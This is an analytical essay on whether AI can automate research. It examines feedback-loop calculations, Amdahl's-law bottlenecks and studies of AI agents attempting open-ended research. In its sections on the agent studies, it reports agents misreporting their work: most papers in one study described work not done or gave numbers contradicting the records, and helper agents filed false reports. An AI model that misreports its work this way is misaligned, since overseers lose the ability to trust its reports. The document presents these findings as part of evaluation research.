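thezvi calls the improvement on the third test a huge jump. He thinks the tests don't give a full picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. All five have a known answer or a measurable result, so they cover the kind of research that premise 1 describes. They don't show whether Astra can choose a worthwhile research question or notice that a measurement has stopped being useful.

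OpenAI's researchers also use AI far more than they did in early 2026. The median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Other models played a significant part in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but spending doesn't measure research output.

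Both companies assessed themselves, and outsiders can check little of what they found. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further and concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

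One remedy would be to publish figures that depend less on judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. This share should rise if computers are replacing researchers.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI could help with AI research without making premise 4 true. If each improvement made the next only slightly easier to find, progress could speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

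Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the gain from better algorithms at about 6.5. The condition then holds if the remaining quantity is more than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

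Suppose a company improves its model by one point through better algorithms alone, which requires making them about 15% more efficient. Because ideas get harder to find, the company then needs about 15% more research effort to keep up the same pace. The next point comes sooner only if the improved model adds more than that to the company's research effort.

The gain so far appears to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

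4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

To reach 15% per point, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

The true gain may well be below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. If the staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so doubling engineers' productivity doesn't double research effort.

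But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Their calculation is therefore decent evidence that the feedback was not self-sustaining on average up to mid-2026, but weak evidence about what happens next.

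A stronger feedback loop might still leave the generality gap open. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI could keep getting better at optimizing code and raising benchmark scores while improving slowly at office work. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

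They also think that AI researchers might make steady progress on algorithms without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. Chollet's definition of intelligence emphasises this weakness in learning, which AI will fix according to premise 4. But an AI that is trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use them, and either discovery would help with unfamiliar tasks of every kind.

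### A proof and a laboratory study

The argument is strongest for proving a famous conjecture. A program such as Lean can check the result, and the model can fail thousands of times without harm. The work doesn't require eyesight or messages from colleagues. Models can already do much of it, as the autumn's mathematics results showed, so the argument hardly needs premise 4.

Even in mathematics, the argument weakens when the question isn't fixed in advance. The Riemann hypothesis was precisely stated, and mathematicians had agreed for 167 years that it was important. A mathematician building a new theory must decide which objects to define and which questions to ask about them. Lean can check that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions are worth having. People also chose the problem and steered the model in that proof. This took little work but may be hard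 to automate.

A months-long laboratory study is a much harder case. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug slows liver disease in mice. They spend three weeks planning, 20 weeks giving the drug and three weeks analysing the results. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, the study would still take 20 weeks instead of 26, which is only 1.3 times as fast.

Checking is slow here too. Four attempts in a row would take about a year and a half, even if planning and analysis were instant. Running them all at once would be quicker but would use more animals, and every attempt would share any flaw in the design. For instance, if the treated mice lived in a warmer part of the room, every attempt could give the same wrong answer. The final measurement would show that their livers were healthier, but not why.

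A developer also couldn't easily train a model on thousands of such studies. A simulation gives quick scores, but only for biology that its designers understood well enough to program. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra set a record on the Vals Science Index, where models analyse measurements from real biology and work out the rules of a simulated system by experimenting on it. The record is good evidence that AI can help with planning and analysis, but the index doesn't test the 20 weeks in between.

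During those weeks, someone has to notice a mislabelled tube, a sick animal or an email from the supplier about a change to the drug. Missed messages and forgotten requirements were among the main reasons agents failed at long office jobs in OSWorld 2.0. Laboratory technicians can notice and remember such things, and an AI that worked with them could be very useful, but people would still do most of the work.

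The best reply is that AI could better choose which studies to run. If nine out of ten candidate drugs for a disease fail in mice and AI could identify most of the failures beforehand, research on the disease would go much faster even if each study took as long as before. How well this works depends on how much existing data can reveal about new drugs, and researchers would still need some slow studies to check the predictions.

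Faster AI research wouldn't shorten the 20 weeks either, but it might eventually produce models and robots that could run the whole study unaided. Many laboratories could then work in parallel without waiting for technicians. However, to run the study unaided, a system would have to reliably notice the mislabelled tube and act on the supplier's email, and current models lack these everyday abilities. AI research would have gone around the gap, but laboratory science would have had to wait for systems with those abilities.

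## The argument that automated science must cross the gap

A laboratory study can fail because nobody read the supplier's email, however well an AI analyses the results. The must-cross argument extends this point to research in general. It concludes that AI can't automate science until models handle unfamiliar and everyday tasks about as well as people do:

1. A research project is a chain of unlike tasks, such as choosing a question, learning to use new equipment or software, running experiments, noticing anomalies, and managing money and people.
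2. The least automated task in the chain limits the whole project.
3. The tasks that AI can't yet do require the same abilities that models lack in games, office work and other everyday tests.

The conclusion is only about AI that meets Karnofsky's definition of PASTA, so AI could be very useful to scientists long before then.

### What researchers do all day

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks research at a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks across six phases: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running models, analysing results and communicating them. Tasks within a single phase can be very different. Running models, for example, includes both spotting a training run that is going wrong and repairing a large cluster of computers. Epoch AI drew up the list from published literature and its own brainstorming, so it is a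 first attempt and not a record of how researchers spend their time.

The list takes its name from O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used the database to examine the work of medical scientists in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They judged which of 14 tasks require only abstract reasoning, which they take to include writing, coding and mathematics. They counted six, such as writing journal articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks qualified. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

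If the 14 tasks took equal time, an AI that did those six instantly would make the work only 1.75 times as fast (14 / 8). But O\*NET rates importance, not time, and Erdil and Barnett describe their labels as guesses, some of which are debatable. They count teaching laboratory procedures as pure reasoning, though students may need to watch someone perform them, and they leave out planning a study, much of which is reading and thinking.

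Their list is good evidence that research consists of different kinds of tasks, but weaker evidence about which of them AI can do, because a model can do some tasks that require more than abstract reasoning. For instance, agents have become much better at operating ordinary software since the list was written.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on tasks that AI can do and 20 on tasks that only people can do. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so automating those tasks can make it at most five times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, and the limit depends entirely on the share of the original time spent on tasks that only people can do.

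| Share of the original time left to people | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

Automating the first 20 days of work therefore raises the speed by only a quarter, while automating the last 20 removes the limit. The limit may be lower in practice because people have to check the AI's work. If checking takes five days, the project takes 25 days and runs four times as fast.

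Running several projects at once avoids the limit only if the 20 days are waiting time. A team can wait for five drugs to take effect at the same time, but a researcher can't spend the same 20 working days on five projects.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI predicts that the least automatable tasks in its own laboratory will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important limits on progress. Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries and labour-saving equipment have already automated large parts of research, yet scientific progress did not accelerate dramatically.

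The fivefold limit assumes, however, that AI's work can't make up for the missing human work. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In a standard economic formula, if AI provides unlimited amounts of the work that used to make up a share p of a project, then for σ below 1:

greatest speed-up = (1 / (1 − p))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With p at 80%, the limit is twofold if σ is 0.3, fivefold if it is 0.5 and about 43-fold if it is 0.7. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing as a sign that bottlenecks are common. They know of no good estimate for the inputs to AI research and can't rule out a value of 1 or more. So the least automated task probably limits research, but nobody knows by how much.

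### What the remaining tasks require

Erdil and Barnett argue that fully automating research would take an AI that can operate software, coordinate with human teams, keep a complex project on course for a long time and handle physical equipment. Such an AI could also do many routine jobs. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers, rather than automating science first.

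This is a prediction about full automation, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it. It also depends on employers putting such an AI to work in ordinary jobs soon after that became possible. AI companies might instead use it on their own research first, and science could then be automated while most offices had changed little. Even then, models would have crossed the gap, because they would have the abilities office work requires.

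Chollet reaches a similar conclusion from his account of intelligence. He compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones (The Decoder, *François Chollet on the end of scaling*). Ndea, the company he founded with Mike Knoop, says faster scientific progress depends on one factor, "AI capable of independent invention and discovery" (Y Combinator, *Ndea*). It aims to build an AI that learns at least as efficiently as people (The Decoder, *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*), so it has a stake in the claim that science needs such a system.

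On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why it should matter whether models can handle what they haven't seen if developers can train them on everything. Chollet answered that adapting to something one was not prepared for separates intelligence from memorization. His argument is especially strong for science, since training data can't include undiscovered results.

But a new result doesn't always need a new way of thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a fifty-year-old conjecture in the same month that it did badly at unfamiliar games. A model may be able to prove many new theorems by combining methods mathematicians already use.

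Chollet's case is stronger for research that changes which questions people ask. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* reports a talk in which the AI researcher Roberta Raileanu argued that most breakthroughs are not solutions to known problems. An AI trying to build a personal computer in the 1800s would never have succeeded by only improving the abacus. It would have needed the vacuum tube, which engineers later invented to amplify radio signals.

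Chollet also warned against reading too much into success at his own games. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that each game takes five or ten minutes to learn, while a person keeps learning for decades. He called the games "the right ingredients at a very small scale".

### Agents with a week to answer a research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these claims more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They had AI agents research the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its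 training data.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. It could also start other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Yet they scored the two papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

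The agent stopped exploring too early when its first ideas failed. In the project on tables, it gave up on six approaches within the first 14 hours, after weak tests on mostly artificial data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.

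The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better experiments.

The agents also ignored simple instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the conference could have rejected them unread for that alone. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use the money and they could check the balance at any time.

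Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness to repeat the project on tables and saw most of the same failures, so these were not specific to one model or harness. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the grading was not blind. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the graders' reviews so that others could check their reading of the evidence, but they released detailed agent logs for only one project because the original paper for the other was still unpublished.

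The study had no human comparison either. The original papers had taken months, so we don't know how well people would have done in six days. But lack of time was probably not the main problem, since both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours.

### Open questions from national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) provides a larger sample, mostly from the natural sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories each proposed an unpublished next step in their own research and listed the conditions a paper about it would have to meet. Nine frontier agents then wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science.

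None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine agents, according to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news report.

Requiring every condition to be met is as strict as binary completion in OSWorld 2.0, but the integrity failures are harder to excuse. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in their agents' final papers. They had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and the main agent caught all five false or mistaken reports that the researchers found in the logs. Better checking might also prevent many of the failures in Welleck's study.

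Lack of scientific knowledge was probably not the main problem. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. When GPT-6 Astra could search the literature and run code, it answered 98% correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. These problems have definite answers, and physicists had already worked out what to ask. In the national laboratories' projects, however, the agents had to plan a study and judge when they had enough evidence.

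### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

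The agents do seem to remove bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If exactly half of such tasks needed no help, independently of one another, a project of five would need no help about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The true figure could be higher if the interventions were concentrated in certain kinds of project.

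OpenAI does not report how much help the agents needed. An intervention could mean reminding an agent which dataset to use or getting it to abandon a hopeless approach. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the data end in July, before Astra's release.

OpenAI also reports that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This is poor evidence that people do nearly all the planning, because stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing the code to carry it out.

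### How closely research resembles the tests

The table compares research activities with the abilities tested in games, office jobs and simulated businesses. A match counts as supported if agents have failed at research in a similar way, and as an analogy if the two activities only look alike.

| Research activity | Ability tested elsewhere | What agents did in research | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
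| Keeping track of instructions, deadlines and results | Tracking state in long office jobs and games | Broke page limits and misjudged the time left | Supported |
| Reporting every result accurately | Reliability over many steps | Most of Welleck's papers failed the integrity check | Supported |
| Pursuing a question for weeks | Long-term coherence in a simulated business | Kept working but did not start again when a plan failed | Partly supported |
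| Managing money | Running a simulated business | Left budgets unspent or spent them too soon | Partly supported |
| Noticing anomalies | Exploring an unfamiliar game | Caught a statistical error in one project | Analogy |
| Learning new equipment | Learning the unknown rules of a game | Handled unfamiliar software, but no physical equipment | Analogy |
| Managing people | Dealing with customers and suppliers | Not tested | Analogy |
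| Choosing a question | None of the tests | People chose the questions | No match |

The best-supported matches concern ordinary carefulness. An agent that forgets a page limit makes the same kind of mistake as the office agents that dropped a requirement partway through a job.

Tests of long-term coherence resemble research less closely. The best models can run a simulated vending machine profitably for a year, but each simulated day is much like the last. A researcher may have to discard weeks of work and start over, and an agent could fail to do that even if it never lost track of its goal.

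The similarity between learning a game and learning a laboratory is weaker still. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, whereas a worn instrument may give two different readings for the same sample. Trials in which models programmed robots suggest that physical work would be hard for them, and Project Vend suggests that managing people would be too, but neither tested models on research.

Kirgis and colleagues think a common weakness is behind the research failures and some puzzle failures. They cite an Epoch AI experiment in which frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could write down what they had learned. Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to settle on a theory too early in the ARC-AGI-3 games. These similarities suggest a shared weakness, but the study's coauthors disagree about whether the research agents lacked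 creativity or judgement, or had become locked into an early belief.

The third premise has a deeper problem. The generality gap covers only what ordinary people can do, and most people can't judge whether an experiment is good enough for a leading conference. The graders' main criticisms concerned this kind of specialised judgement. If expert judgement is what's missing, developers might be able to supply it by training models on more research, without making them any better at expense claims or puzzle games. But the agents also needed to recognise when a plan had failed and try something else, which is an everyday ability.

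### Reorganizing research around AI

People divide research into tasks that suit people, but AI need not divide it the same way. Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might make progress by routes unlike current human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss what mattered. AI agents may not need to do some tasks at all, such as writing memos to one another. An agent with poor judgement about experiments could also make up for it by running a hundred where a person would run three. A high value of σ describes this kind of substitution.

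Developers could also have one model propose research and another reject it. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the right faults, so developers might be able to use such reviews in training. However, both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and we can't tell whether this one would recognise a good paper.

A better harness might also help. Some experts thought tighter constraints would have solved part of the agents' problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*. Kirgis and colleagues had already asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign their harness after some pilot runs. The model changed many rules, but none of its changes seemed to address the main faults.

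Reorganization also can't shorten a wait that is part of the experiment, such as the 20 weeks of treatment in the mouse study.

### What a fivefold gain would do

Even if people remained a bottleneck, research that ran five times as fast would produce fifty years of results in a decade. Someone hoping for new medicines might not care whether this counted as automated science.

The effect on the economy might be more modest. Erdil and Barnett calculate from published estimates that research and development added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. If research ran five times as fast and contributed five times as much, it would add 2 points a year, and labour productivity would grow by about 3.5% a year instead of 1.9%. This estimate is generous because new ideas tend to get harder to find, but growth that fast would still transform living standards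 within a few decades.

A fivefold gain also requires AI to take over 80% of the work in most fields. That is plausible for research done entirely on computers, but much less plausible for the medical scientists' tasks.

### Abilities that improved during 2026

Evidence about what models can't do has gone out of date quickly. The two models that Kirgis and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored below 8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models, which may well do better.

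Rapid improvement is good evidence against the view that automated science must be far off, but not against the argument that it must cross the gap. If models acquire the missing abilities within a few years and then automate science, they will have crossed the gap sooner than sceptics expected.

Welleck's study is an early test of how much the improvement in games matters for research. If learning unfamiliar rules had been the main obstacle, Astra should have been far better at open-ended research than earlier models. It reportedly did best, but none of its 15 papers met all the conditions. Research therefore seems to require something the games don't test, although an all-or-nothing standard could also hide a large improvement. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) had written in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.
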